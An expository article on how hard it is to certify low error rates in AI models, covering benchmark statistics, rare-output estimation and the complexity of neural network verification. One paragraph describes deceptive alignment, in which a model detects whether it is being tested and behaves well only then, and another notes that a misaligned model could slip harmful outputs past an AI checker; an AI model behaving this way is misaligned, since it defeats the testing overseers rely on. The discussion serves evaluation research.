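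Random testing is fast only when ε is not too small. A threshold of $2^{-100}$ can be written in a few characters, but certifying it by random testing takes about $4 \times 10^{30}$ tests. As ε shrinks towards the probability of a single input, the gap question turns into the zero-error question and becomes just as hard.

### A current measurement

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes results for a set of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions, and each model answers every question once. If a model had answered all 3,000 without an error, that would have been just enough to certify an error rate below one in a thousand for questions of this kind.

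The best model is far from that. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it gets about 12% of the questions, or 360, wrong. It declines to answer or partially answers the remaining 9%.

With 3,000 questions, Hoeffding's bound gives a margin of 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. The usual normal approximation gives a margin of 1.2 points because it takes into account that a rate near 12% fluctuates less than one near 50%. The error rate is therefore probably between 10.8% and 13.2%, though rounding in the published scores could shift this by up to a point. Counting partial answers and refusals as errors too raises the rate to 21%, so the choice of error checker affects the result much more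 here than the number of questions does.

The company's "hallucination rate" has a wider margin. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly, which for Claude Fable 5.2 is 12 of every 21, or about 57%. Only about 630 questions enter into this figure, so its margin is about 4 points before rounding. Chance can't explain a drop as large as the one Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September 2026, from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. But it could explain a gap of a point or two, so the rate can't reliably rank models that close together.

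### What the formulas assume

These calculations require test inputs that are fresh and independent. A model that saw the test questions in training can pass from memory, in which case the result doesn't apply to new questions. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing scores on its public and private questions. Across 86 models, the average difference in net score was only 0.2 points, so exposure to the public questions does not seem to have raised scores much.

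Dependence between inputs is a less obvious problem. If the 3,000 questions came in groups of ten that a model always got right or wrong together, they would provide only as much information as 300 independent questions, and the margin of 1.2 points would grow to 3.7. In an extreme case, a million consecutive frames from a car's camera on one sunny afternoon are closer to a single test than to a million independent ones.

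The test questions also have to come from the same distribution as the questions the model will get in use. When Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, most models' net scores fell, although the models had not changed. The questions also differ from what users ask. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, an AI agent wrote the original set from academic and industry sources. The 12% is therefore an error rate on questions of that sort, and the rate could be very different on a lawyer's or programmer's own questions.

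A certified rate does carry over to a different distribution $D'$ if the two are close enough in a specific sense. If no input is more than $r$ times as likely under $D'$ as under the test distribution $D$, then

$$\mathrm{err}_{D'}(M) = \sum_{x \text{ an error}} D'(x) \;\leq\; r \sum_{x \text{ an error}} D(x) = r \cdot \mathrm{err}_{D}(M).$$

If some inputs are up to $r = 1{,}000$ times as likely in use as in testing, a certified error rate of one in a million guarantees only that the error rate in use is at most one in a thousand. If users send inputs that the test distribution never produces, no finite $r$ exists and there is no guarantee.

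Small changes in wording can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested models. They then estimated how often each version led to a harmful answer. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability for Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A tester who used only the original wording would have judged the model safe on that question.

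Testing can be no more reliable than the error checker. If the checker catches only half of the errors, the true error rate can be twice the certified one. If it raises one false alarm per thousand correct outputs, a test of 3 million inputs produces about 3,000 false alarms, and someone has to review each one. If people check every output themselves, at five minutes each, 3 million outputs take 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work for one person.

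Testers therefore often use another language model as the checker. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) point out that this can turn a vague property into a formal one. For example, "the model writes buggy code" can mean that GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code contains bugs. The test then measures how often GPT-4 answers yes, which may differ from how often the code has bugs. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable misaligned model could produce harmful outputs that the checker doesn't detect.

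Finally, the model has to behave the same way in tests as in use. Wu and Hilton discuss deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model looks for signs of whether it is in training or deployment and behaves well only in training. A program whose output depends only on its input can do this only if training and deployment inputs differ, for example because the training inputs contain an implausible scenario or a date in the past. In the simplest case, one input bit is 0 in every test and 1 in every real use, so even billions of tests give no information about how the model behaves in use.

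Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability. If that distribution makes some real inputs a million times rarer than they are in use, then by the formula above, guaranteeing an error rate of one in a thousand in use requires certifying one in a billion in the test.

### Rates too small to test directly

Thresholds that low are also common in engineering. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives $10^{-9}$ failures per flight hour as an example threshold for aircraft. Certifying that an aircraft meets this threshold at 95% confidence takes 3 billion failure-free flight hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would need about 34 years.

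In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no feasible amount of testing could establish such low failure rates for life-critical software. They also considered combining several separately written programs. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, so someone has to show that the failures are independent. Doing so by experiment takes as much testing as measuring the joint failure rate directly.

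Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a Bayesian argument. Suppose a system has run for $t$ hours without a failure, and before that every failure rate seemed equally plausible. Then the probability that it survives another $s$ hours is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures. To be 99% sure of the next 1,000 hours, the operator first needs 99,000 hours without a failure. Stronger claims have to rest on other evidence, such as knowledge of how the system works.

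A learned model that only classifies pictures is easier to test than flight software in a real aircraft, because a computer can run it thousands of times a second. Random testing is much less practical when each test is slow. If an AI agent needs an hour for each task, the 3 million tasks needed to certify an error rate below one in a million take 3 million hours.

He and colleagues nevertheless recommend trying to prove a bound on the failure rate of robots and self-driving cars, rather than that they never fail, because statistical methods can be used to prove a bound but not the absence of failures. They add that a bound is still difficult to prove when failures are rare, because most of the available data contains little information about them.

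### Making rare errors common

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by drawing inputs from a distribution $Q$ under which errors are more common, and then correcting for the change. An input that $Q$ makes a thousand times more likely counts for a thousandth as much. In symbols,

$$\mathrm{err}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\, C(x, M(x))\right].$$

Suppose the inputs are uniformly random bits and the model errs only when 20 particular bits are all 1, which happens about once in a million inputs. A thousand uniformly random tests will almost certainly find no error. If the tester instead sets each of those 20 bits to 1 with probability 0.9, about 12% of the inputs trigger the error. To correct for the changed probabilities, the tester counts each error as $(0.5/0.9)^{20}$, or about 7.8 millionths, of an error. The average over a thousand such tests usually estimates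 the true error rate to within about 10%.

This works because the tester knew which inputs to sample more often. Suppose the model also errs when the 20 bits are all 0. The true error rate doubles, but the biased distribution produces 20 zeros only once in $10^{20}$ draws, so the estimate stays at about one in a million and nothing in the results reveals the mistake. The method is still unbiased, since the average over infinitely many runs would be correct, but almost every run gives about half the true value.

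Multilevel splitting needs a score for how close an input is to causing an error, but the tester doesn't have to know in advance which inputs cause errors. The tester starts with, say, 1,000 random inputs, keeps the 100 with the highest scores, and copies them until there are 1,000 again. The tester then makes small random changes so that the copies differ, rejecting any change that takes an input's score below the lowest score among the 100 survivors. If each round keeps a tenth of the inputs and errors appear after six rounds, the estimated error rate is $(1/10)^6$, or one in a million. This takes a few thousand inputs, plus the computation for the random changes. If the score doesn't rise as inputs get closer to causing an error, as when a model fails on one arbitrary password, repeating the rounds doesn't help the tester find the error.

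No method can quickly and reliably estimate the error rate to within a factor of two for every model, unless randomised methods can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time. Such a method could distinguish a model with no bad inputs from a model with one, and could therefore decide whether a formula is satisfiable.

### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton tested how well such methods work on three small language models, with one, two and four layers. They generated random inputs of eight kinds, such as strings of Python code, and asked how often a particular token (a word or piece of a word) would be the model's top choice to come next. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) inputs of each kind. They chose tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and gave each method a budget of 65,536 runs. With that budget, ordinary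 testing can certify only that a rate is below about one in 22,000.

Two of their methods use importance sampling. The first makes each input token more or less likely according to its effect on the target's score. The second moves through the space of inputs by changing one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that matter only together, and it did better than the first on the larger models. A third method splits the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes just before choosing a token, into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent, which turns $n$ real samples into $n^2$ artificial ones. Unlike the first two, it doesn't search for inputs that produce the target.

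Both importance sampling methods beat the recombination method, and all three beat ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton are interested in recombination because it doesn't require finding an input that triggers the target, which can be infeasible. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input with a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

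*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison on the same models and got a different ranking. The importance sampling methods often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, and recombination was the strongest of the older methods. One likely reason for the difference is that Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. This removed the zeros, but it requires the true probabilities, which a tester who needs an estimate doesn't have.

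Parulekar and Liu also applied multilevel splitting to the activations, with the target token's lead over its closest rival as the score. When overestimates and underestimates count about equally, this method beats recombination on two of the three models and roughly ties on the other. Recombination does better when underestimates count for much more, because it tends to overestimate. Underestimates are the worse mistake when checking a threshold, since they can lead to approving a bad model. The splitting method's worst underestimates came from a poor fit between the real activations and the distribution Parulekar and Liu assumed for them. Its results are therefore estimates, without the kind of guarantee that 3 million failure-free tests provide. The true probabilities of the rarest tokens are also known only roughly, because a token with probability $10^{-9}$ appears about four times in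 $2^{32}$ inputs.

In these experiments the inputs are random and the model always gives the same output for the same input. Deployed language models usually sample their outputs at random, so the same question can get a safe answer a thousand times and then a harmful one. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests and sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each model. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When its answers were sampled, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

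Angell and colleagues estimated these probabilities with fewer samples. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, collected answers from it, and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. The results generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer. This confirms the method only for probabilities that 10,000 samples can measure, which excludes its estimates of below one in a million for some requests. Even at one in a thousand, 10 harmful answers in 10,000 samples give a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in a thousand.

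Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead. They estimate, for each query in a small test set, the probability $p$ that the model responds with a given harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for high scores the fraction $S(\psi)$ of queries above ψ should follow

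$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to forecast the worst query in a much larger set. When they used 900 queries about making dangerous substances to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their wider tests of worst-query forecasts for such requests, 34% of the forecasts were too low.

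Most of these experiments used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because it can be calculated with a single run of the model. The methods of Angell and colleagues could supply better values of $p$, since they cover any answer that the judge classifies as harmful. The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test set, and that the ten highest scores already follow the straight line. A rare kind of query that is missing from the 900 and behaves differently from the rest would not affect the forecast.

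## How a neural network's architecture changes the difficulty

The hardness proofs so far build models out of arbitrary Boolean formulas. A neural network instead multiplies numbers by weights, adds them up, applies a simple function to each sum, and repeats this layer by layer. Its designer chooses the number of layers, units per layer and inputs, as well as the precision of the arithmetic. Restricting any of these might make the zero-error question easy, but few of the restrictions researchers have studied make it easy, and most of those that do exclude the networks people want to use. Random testing works the same way for every architecture, since the tester only has to run the network.

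### Logic gates from ReLU units

Most of the results concern ReLU networks. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, $z$, and outputs $\max(0, z)$. The units form layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The hidden layers are those between the input and the output.

If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can compute the three logical operations as

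$$\text{NOT } x = 1 - x, \qquad x \text{ AND } y = \max(0,\, x + y - 1), \qquad x \text{ OR } y = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x - y).$$

For example, AND gives $\max(0, 1) = 1$ when both inputs are 1 and $\max(0, 0) = 0$ when only one is. A network can evaluate any formula by chaining these operations, using about one unit for each AND or OR.

The inputs of a neural network can also lie between 0 and 1, where the gates no longer work as logical operations. For example, the formula "(a AND a) OR (NOT a AND NOT a)" is a tautology because it is equivalent to "a OR NOT a". But at a = 1/2 both ANDs give 0, so the network outputs 0. If an output of 0 counts as an error, the network has a counterexample although the formula has none.

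To prevent this, we can add a penalty for each input:

$$p(x) = x - \max(0,\, 2x - 1).$$

The penalty rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1/2 at $x = 1/2$ and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. Between 0 and 1 it is zero only at the two ends. Let $F(x)$ be the output of the gates, and let the network compute

$$N(x) = F(x) + p(x_1) + \dots + p(x_n).$$

Neither part can be negative, so $N(x)$ is 0 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and the formula is false for those values. So the network's output is above 0 on all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the formula is a tautology. In the example, the output at a = 1/2 is now 1/2, which is not an error.

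With real-valued inputs, a single point has probability zero under a uniform distribution, so a network that errs only at a few points has an error rate of zero. If every output below some positive cutoff counts as an error, any counterexample is surrounded by others, which makes the error rate positive. The reduction still works if the cutoff is small enough.

### Reluplex and the repaired proof

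Katz, Barrett and colleagues first proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in an appendix to *Reluplex* (2017), a paper about a verification program. The theorem is right, but both halves of the proof had gaps. Sälzer and Lange describe and repair them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an earlier version of which appeared as *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

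The gap in the hardness half concerned inputs between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues used the function $\max(0, \varepsilon - x) + \max(0, x + \varepsilon - 1)$, where ε is a small constant, not an error threshold. They took an output of at most ε to mean that $x$ is close to 0 or 1. But Sälzer and Lange point out that every $x$ between 0 and 1 meets this condition. With ε = 0.1, for example, $x = 0.5$ gives an output of 0. They replace the function with $|x - 1/2| - 1/2$, which is the penalty above with the opposite sign. Katz and colleagues also corrected this half in a later version of their paper.

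The other half has to show that every violation has a short proof. Katz and colleagues proposed the violating input itself, but they gave no limit on how many digits it might need, and a real number can have infinitely many. Sälzer and Lange instead record one bit for each unit, showing whether its weighted sum is positive or the unit outputs 0. Once these bits are fixed, the network computes a linear function, so finding an input that matches the bits and violates the property is a linear program, which takes polynomial time to solve. A standard theorem also guarantees that a solvable linear program has a solution with a limited number of digits, so some violating input is short.

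In this proof, the difficulty comes from choosing the pattern of active and inactive ReLU units. A network with ten ReLU units has at most 1,024 patterns, so solving 1,024 linear programs is enough to answer the question, however many inputs the network has. Each additional unit can double that number. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested their program have 300 units each, so each network could have up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$ patterns.

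Some papers call neural network verification NP-complete and others call it coNP-complete, depending on which answer they treat as "yes". *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) asks whether an input with some property exists, and the property is usually a violation. This version is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and a violating input proves a "yes". The zero-error question asks whether no such input exists, so it is coNP-complete. The label "SAT" also varies between papers. In Isac and colleagues' paper it means that an input with the property exists, but in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) it means that every input meets the specification.

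### One hidden layer is enough

A network of logic gates can have many layers, so limiting depth might seem to help. Sälzer and Lange showed that one hidden layer and a single output are already enough for hardness. They turn a 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses into a network that computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| x_i - \tfrac{1}{2} \right| \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max(0,\, 1 - s_j),$$

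where $s_j$ is the sum of the three terms in clause $j$, with $1 - x$ for a negated variable. The first sum reaches its maximum, $n/2$, only when every input is 0 or 1. Each clause that fails then subtracts 1. So the output reaches $n/2$ somewhere exactly when the formula has a solution. An absolute value takes two ReLU units, so a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network with 600 hidden units.

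Sälzer and Lange also used a separate eight-layer construction to prove that the problem stays NP-hard even if every weight and constant is 0, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

In the one-layer construction the inputs range over a cube, and the solutions sit at its corners. That leaves open whether the cube is the source of the difficulty. Froese and colleagues ruled this out in their 2024 paper on injectivity. They proved that deciding whether the output of a one-hidden-layer network stays at or below a number $t$ is coNP-hard for every $t$ and for every set of inputs that contains a small ball. Their network comes from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights $w_{ij}$:

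$$\phi(x) = \sum_{\text{edges } ij} w_{ij}\, |x_i - x_j|.$$

If we divide the nodes into two groups and set $x$ to 0 for one group and 1 for the other, the output is the total weight of the edges between the groups. Deciding whether some division gives a positive total is NP-complete. Halving all the inputs halves the output, so if the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points as close to zero as we like. Adding constants to the units moves this behaviour from zero to any chosen point.

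This covers a common check, whether small changes to one picture can change its label. However, the hard networks are special because all their units switch on or off exactly at the centre of the ball of inputs being checked. If no unit switches inside the ball, the network is linear there and a single linear program gives the answer.

### Input dimension and linear regions

The next parameter is the number of inputs. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a flat boundary, which is a line if the network has two inputs and a plane if it has three. Together the boundaries cut the input space into linear regions, on each of which the network computes a single linear function. With $N$ hidden units in one layer and $d$ inputs, the number of regions is at most

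$$\binom{N}{0} + \binom{N}{1} + \dots + \binom{N}{d}.$$

Ferlez and Shoukry use this bound to show that verifying networks with one hidden layer takes polynomial time if the number of inputs is fixed. Their algorithm goes through the regions and solves a few linear programs for each. The table gives the bound for 100 hidden units and the time needed to check that many regions at a thousand a second.

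| Inputs | Most linear regions | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 5 seconds |
| 5 | 79 million | 22 hours |
| 10 | 19 trillion | about 600 years |
| 20 | $7 \times 10^{20}$ | 22 billion years |
| 50 | $7 \times 10^{29}$ | $2 \times 10^{19}$ years |

A hundred units have about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ on-off patterns. The share of these that can occur rises from almost none with five inputs to more than half with 50. Depth also multiplies the exponent in the number of regions, which can grow like $N^{hd}$ for a network with $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden layers of $N$ units each. With five inputs and three layers of 100 units, $N^{hd}$ is on the order of $10^{30}$.

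A better method might avoid going through all the regions. Ideally, its running time would be something like $2^d \cdot N^3$, where the number of inputs $d$ does not appear in the exponent of $N$. Problems with such a method are called fixed-parameter tractable. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that verification is unlikely to be one of them, even for one hidden layer. Their proof starts from the problem of finding $k$ people in a social network who are all friends with each other. It reduces this problem to verification, with the number of inputs growing only in proportion to $k$. If verification were fixed-parameter tractable, the friends problem would be too, which theorists doubt because it is W[1]-hard. Each added layer makes verification hard for a further level of the hierarchy of classes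 that includes W[1].

The same paper concludes that going through the regions is essentially optimal under ETH, because any method needs time $N^{cd}$ for some constant $c > 0$ when the depth is fixed. The current version dates from September 2026, a month before ETH was refuted, so this lower bound no longer has a proof. The W[1]-hardness result does not depend on ETH. If theorists are right about the friends problem, the exponent must still grow with the number of inputs, but it could grow much more slowly than $d$.

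Other properties of the same network can be easier to check. An algorithm by Froese and colleagues decides whether a single layer maps two different inputs to the same output in time $(d+1)^d$ times a polynomial, where $d$ is the input dimension. When $d = 5$, the first factor is 7,776, regardless of how many units the layer has. The 2026 paper shows that this advantage probably disappears for networks with two or more hidden layers.

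### How narrow a network can be

A network with one input and one hidden layer of $N$ units has at most $N + 1$ linear regions, so verification is easy. If the number of layers can grow, verification is NP-hard even with one input. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) investigated how few units each hidden layer can have while verification remains NP-hard.

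At width 1, verification takes polynomial time. Each layer applies one ReLU to one number, so the output never switches between rising and falling as the input increases. Each layer can therefore add at most one bend to the function's graph, and 1,000 layers give at most 1,001 straight pieces to check. At width 2, the two units can compute $2p(x)$, twice the penalty function above, whose graph is shaped like a tent. Applying it 30 times gives a zigzag with over a billion pieces. This alone doesn't prove that verification is hard at width 2, which remains an open question.

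At width 4, finding a violating input between 0 and 1 is NP-complete. The proof has to store a whole setting of the variables in one number. Binary digits would not work, because the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at $x = 1/2$ and the output of a ReLU network can't jump. Bournez and colleagues instead write the number in base 4, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false. "True, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, which is 29/64. Numbers that start with 1 lie below 1/2 and numbers that start with 3 are at least 3/4, so a network can read the first digit with a function that rises in the gap between them, such as

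$$g(x) = \max(0,\, 4x - 2) - \max(0,\, 4x - 3).$$

The function $g(x)$ is 0 for $x$ up to 1/2 and 1 from 3/4 onwards. Computing $4x - 1 - 2g(x)$ then removes the first base-4 digit of $x$. For example, it turns 29/64, which is 0.131 in base 4, into 13/16, which is 0.31. The network can then go on to the next variable.

If the user guarantees that only these $2^n$ encodings occur as inputs, width 3 (three units in each layer) is enough for hardness. Deciding whether the output is 0 on all of them is coNP-complete, counting those with output 0 is #P-complete, and deciding whether the output is 0 on more than half of them is PP-complete. If an output of 0 is an error and the encodings are equally likely, this last problem is the exact-threshold question at ε = 1/2.

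Other real inputs cause the same problem as a = 1/2 above, because $g$ gives a fraction between 1/2 and 3/4. Bournez and colleagues solve this by applying a sub-network of width 2 $n$ times. Its result is 0 only very close to the valid encodings, and the network needs a fourth unit per layer to carry that result. This extends the NP- and coNP-completeness results to all inputs between 0 and 1. It is not known whether the counting and majority results also extend to these inputs, or how complex verification is for them at widths 2 and 3.

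### Approximating the largest output

A user may not need the exact maximum of a network's output. If the output is a predicted temperature, knowing the maximum to within a degree could be enough. The 2026 paper by Froese and colleagues proves that approximating the maximum to within any factor is NP-hard, but this result is weaker than it sounds. Over a small ball around zero, the graph network above has a positive maximum if some division has a positive total, and a maximum of 0 otherwise. An estimate within a factor of a million must still be positive in the first case and 0 in the second, so it decides the original question. The argument does not cover an estimate with a fixed margin, such as one degree.

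The network built from a 3-SAT formula does cover some fixed margins. Its maximum is $n/2$ if the formula has a solution and at most $n/2 - 1$ if it has none. When there is no solution, rounding every coordinate of an input to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives a point where some clause fails. If the rounding moves the coordinates by a total of $\delta$, the first sum at the original input is $\delta$ below its maximum, and the failed clause still subtracts at least $1 - \delta$. The output is therefore at least 1 below $n/2$, so a method that finds the maximum to within 0.4 can decide satisfiability. Bournez and colleagues prove a similar result for the smallest output of networks of width 3 and 4, using the known hardness of approximating how many clauses a setting can satisfy.

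A single input can determine a network's maximum output but barely changes its error rate, so allowing slack in the output value doesn't have the same effect as allowing slack in the error rate.

### Precision and activation functions

The proofs for real inputs assume that a network calculates with exact numbers. Computers round, and many deployed networks are quantised, meaning they store numbers in only a few bits, often eight. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) recount in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that after a verifier had proved the idealised version of a network robust, researchers constructed counterexamples for its floating-point version. A guarantee about exact arithmetic may therefore not hold for the program that runs.

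Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard if the specification can refer to individual bits of the output. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, coNP, PP and the polynomial hierarchy, so quantisation would seem to make verification much harder.

Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, found that this holds only in a particular setting, where the verifier receives an exact network together with a separate instruction saying how many bits to use. Their classification, for the problem of finding a violating input, is:

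| Network | Linear specifications | Bit-level specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact, with a separate bit width, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact, with a separate bit width, floating-point with a fixed exponent size | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact, with a separate bit width, general floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXP |

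NEXP is the exponential counterpart of NP: its "yes" answers have proofs of at most exponential length.

Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the quantised network, while Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the richer specifications. Neither explanation is enough on its own, because the table shows that the problem falls outside NP only when bit-level specifications and a separate bit width occur together. The hardness proof needs very large numbers to encode formulas in which "there is" and "for all" alternate. A variable that depends on 20 earlier ones needs a table of up to $2^{20}$ entries, which the proof stores in a single number of about a million bits. Writing down the bit width takes only 21 binary digits, so the description of the problem stays short. This extra difficulty does not arise for an ordinary 8-bit network, where the zero-error question remains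 coNP-complete.

It is unclear whether any algorithm can exactly verify networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid $1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Isac and colleagues proved that such an algorithm exists for networks that may use the sigmoid, tanh and two other functions if and only if some algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether the latter algorithm exists, and the problem was still open when they wrote. Allowing a small tolerance in the output makes verification decidable and NP-complete.

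### Applying a network repeatedly

A robot's controller may run the same network thousands of times, with each step depending on the result of the last. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study a simple version in which a ReLU network of width 4 maps four numbers between 0 and 1 to four others in the same range, which become its next input. They ask whether some starting point in a given box leads to a state in a given target region.

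The answer depends on the limit on the number of steps:

- If the verification method may take time polynomial in the number of steps, the problem is NP-complete.
- If it may only take time polynomial in the number of digits of the limit, the problem is NEXP-complete. A limit of ten digits allows up to 10 billion steps.
- If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable, which means that no program answers it correctly for every network.

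NEXP-complete problems provably lie outside NP, so this hardness doesn't depend on an assumption such as P ≠ NP.

The proof builds a network that simulates a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. The first two of the four numbers encode the tape to the left and right of the machine's position, again in base 4 with the digits 1 and 3, and the second also encodes the machine's internal state. The third is working space. The fourth becomes positive and stays positive once the machine reads an invalid digit, so a starting point that encodes no tape can't falsely indicate that the machine halts. Determining whether the network ever reaches the target is therefore equivalent to determining whether the machine ever halts, which Alan Turing proved undecidable.

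An unlimited tape requires numbers with unlimited digits. A real device that stores its state in four 32-bit numbers has $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, possible states, so it eventually repeats a state, and an algorithm can in principle check everything it does. The results with a step limit are therefore the ones relevant to controllers.

Bournez and colleagues also cover networks of width 6 with most common smooth activation functions. In this version, the answer must be "yes" if some output is within a distance δ of the target and "no" if every output is more than 2δ away. The problem is still NP-complete, so here too, allowing some tolerance in the output doesn't make it easy.

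### Transformers and unlimited inputs

Language models are transformers, which read a sequence of tokens and use attention to combine information from different positions. The theoretical results mostly concern simplified versions, such as transformers with unique-hard attention, where each position takes information only from the one other position with the highest score. Deployed models use softmax attention, which takes a weighted average over many positions.

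Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, proved that deciding whether a transformer with unique-hard attention accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with an exponential amount of memory. If accepting an input means that the model errs on it, this is the problem of deciding whether the model ever errs. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same inputs is equally hard.

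The reason is that a small transformer can require a very long input. One of their examples accepts only sequences of the form

$$\texttt{0000a\#0001b\#0010a\#}\ \dots\ \texttt{1111b\#}$$

in which a four-bit counter goes up by one from each block to the next. At each "#", attention selects the nearest earlier "#", and the transformer compares the two counters. The shortest accepted input has 16 blocks of six symbols. With a 40-bit counter the transformer is only moderately larger, but the shortest accepted input has about a trillion blocks.

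The full proof places many such sequences one after another, as the rows of a table. Attention can also select the most recent block with the same counter value, which is the cell directly above. Each row can then record one step of a computation that uses an exponential amount of memory, and the number of steps can reach $2^{2^n}$ for a transformer whose size is polynomial in $n$. At $n = 10$, a counterexample can therefore have about $10^{308}$ rows, which is too many to write down.

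The complexity is somewhat lower if each position attends only to earlier positions and always takes the leftmost of those with the highest score; the problem is then in NEXP. Bergsträßer and colleagues cite proofs that verification is undecidable for both softmax attention and attention that averages over all the highest-scoring positions, when the model has no position encodings and its arithmetic has no fixed limit on precision.

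All of these results allow inputs of any length, but a deployed model has a context limit. If that limit is at most polynomial in the size of the model, every counterexample is short, so the zero-error question is in coNP again. For example, with a limit of a million tokens and a vocabulary of 131,072, a counterexample takes up at most about 2 megabytes. The question is still coNP-hard, since a transformer can evaluate formulas too.

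Even for a model without a context limit, extremely long inputs matter little if the threshold is above zero, because any distribution over finite inputs gives very little probability to inputs beyond some length. If only one input in 10 billion is longer than a million tokens, the tester can count all such inputs as errors, which raises the measured error rate by at most one in 10 billion.

### Architectures that make verification easier

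Besides networks with few units, few inputs or width 1, there are several families for which some checks take polynomial time. Ferlez and Shoukry give an algorithm for verifying two-level lattice networks, which compute a set of linear functions, take the minimum within each of several groups, and output the largest minimum. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of units when the number of inputs is fixed. Any ReLU network can be converted to this form, but the conversion can make it exponentially larger, because a deep network can have exponentially many different linear pieces and a lattice network needs a separate set of weights for each. The converted network may therefore be too large to build, even though verification takes time polynomial in its size.

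In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are zero or positive, which makes the output a bowl-shaped function of the input. Linear programming can therefore find the smallest output exactly, so checking that the output never falls below a limit takes polynomial time. Checking an upper limit doesn't become easy in the same way, because the largest output can lie at any corner of the input region. The 2026 paper by Froese and colleagues has a related result about the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. Computing this constant is NP-hard for general networks with one hidden layer, but takes polynomial time for input-convex networks if we measure changes by adding up the differences in all coordinates.

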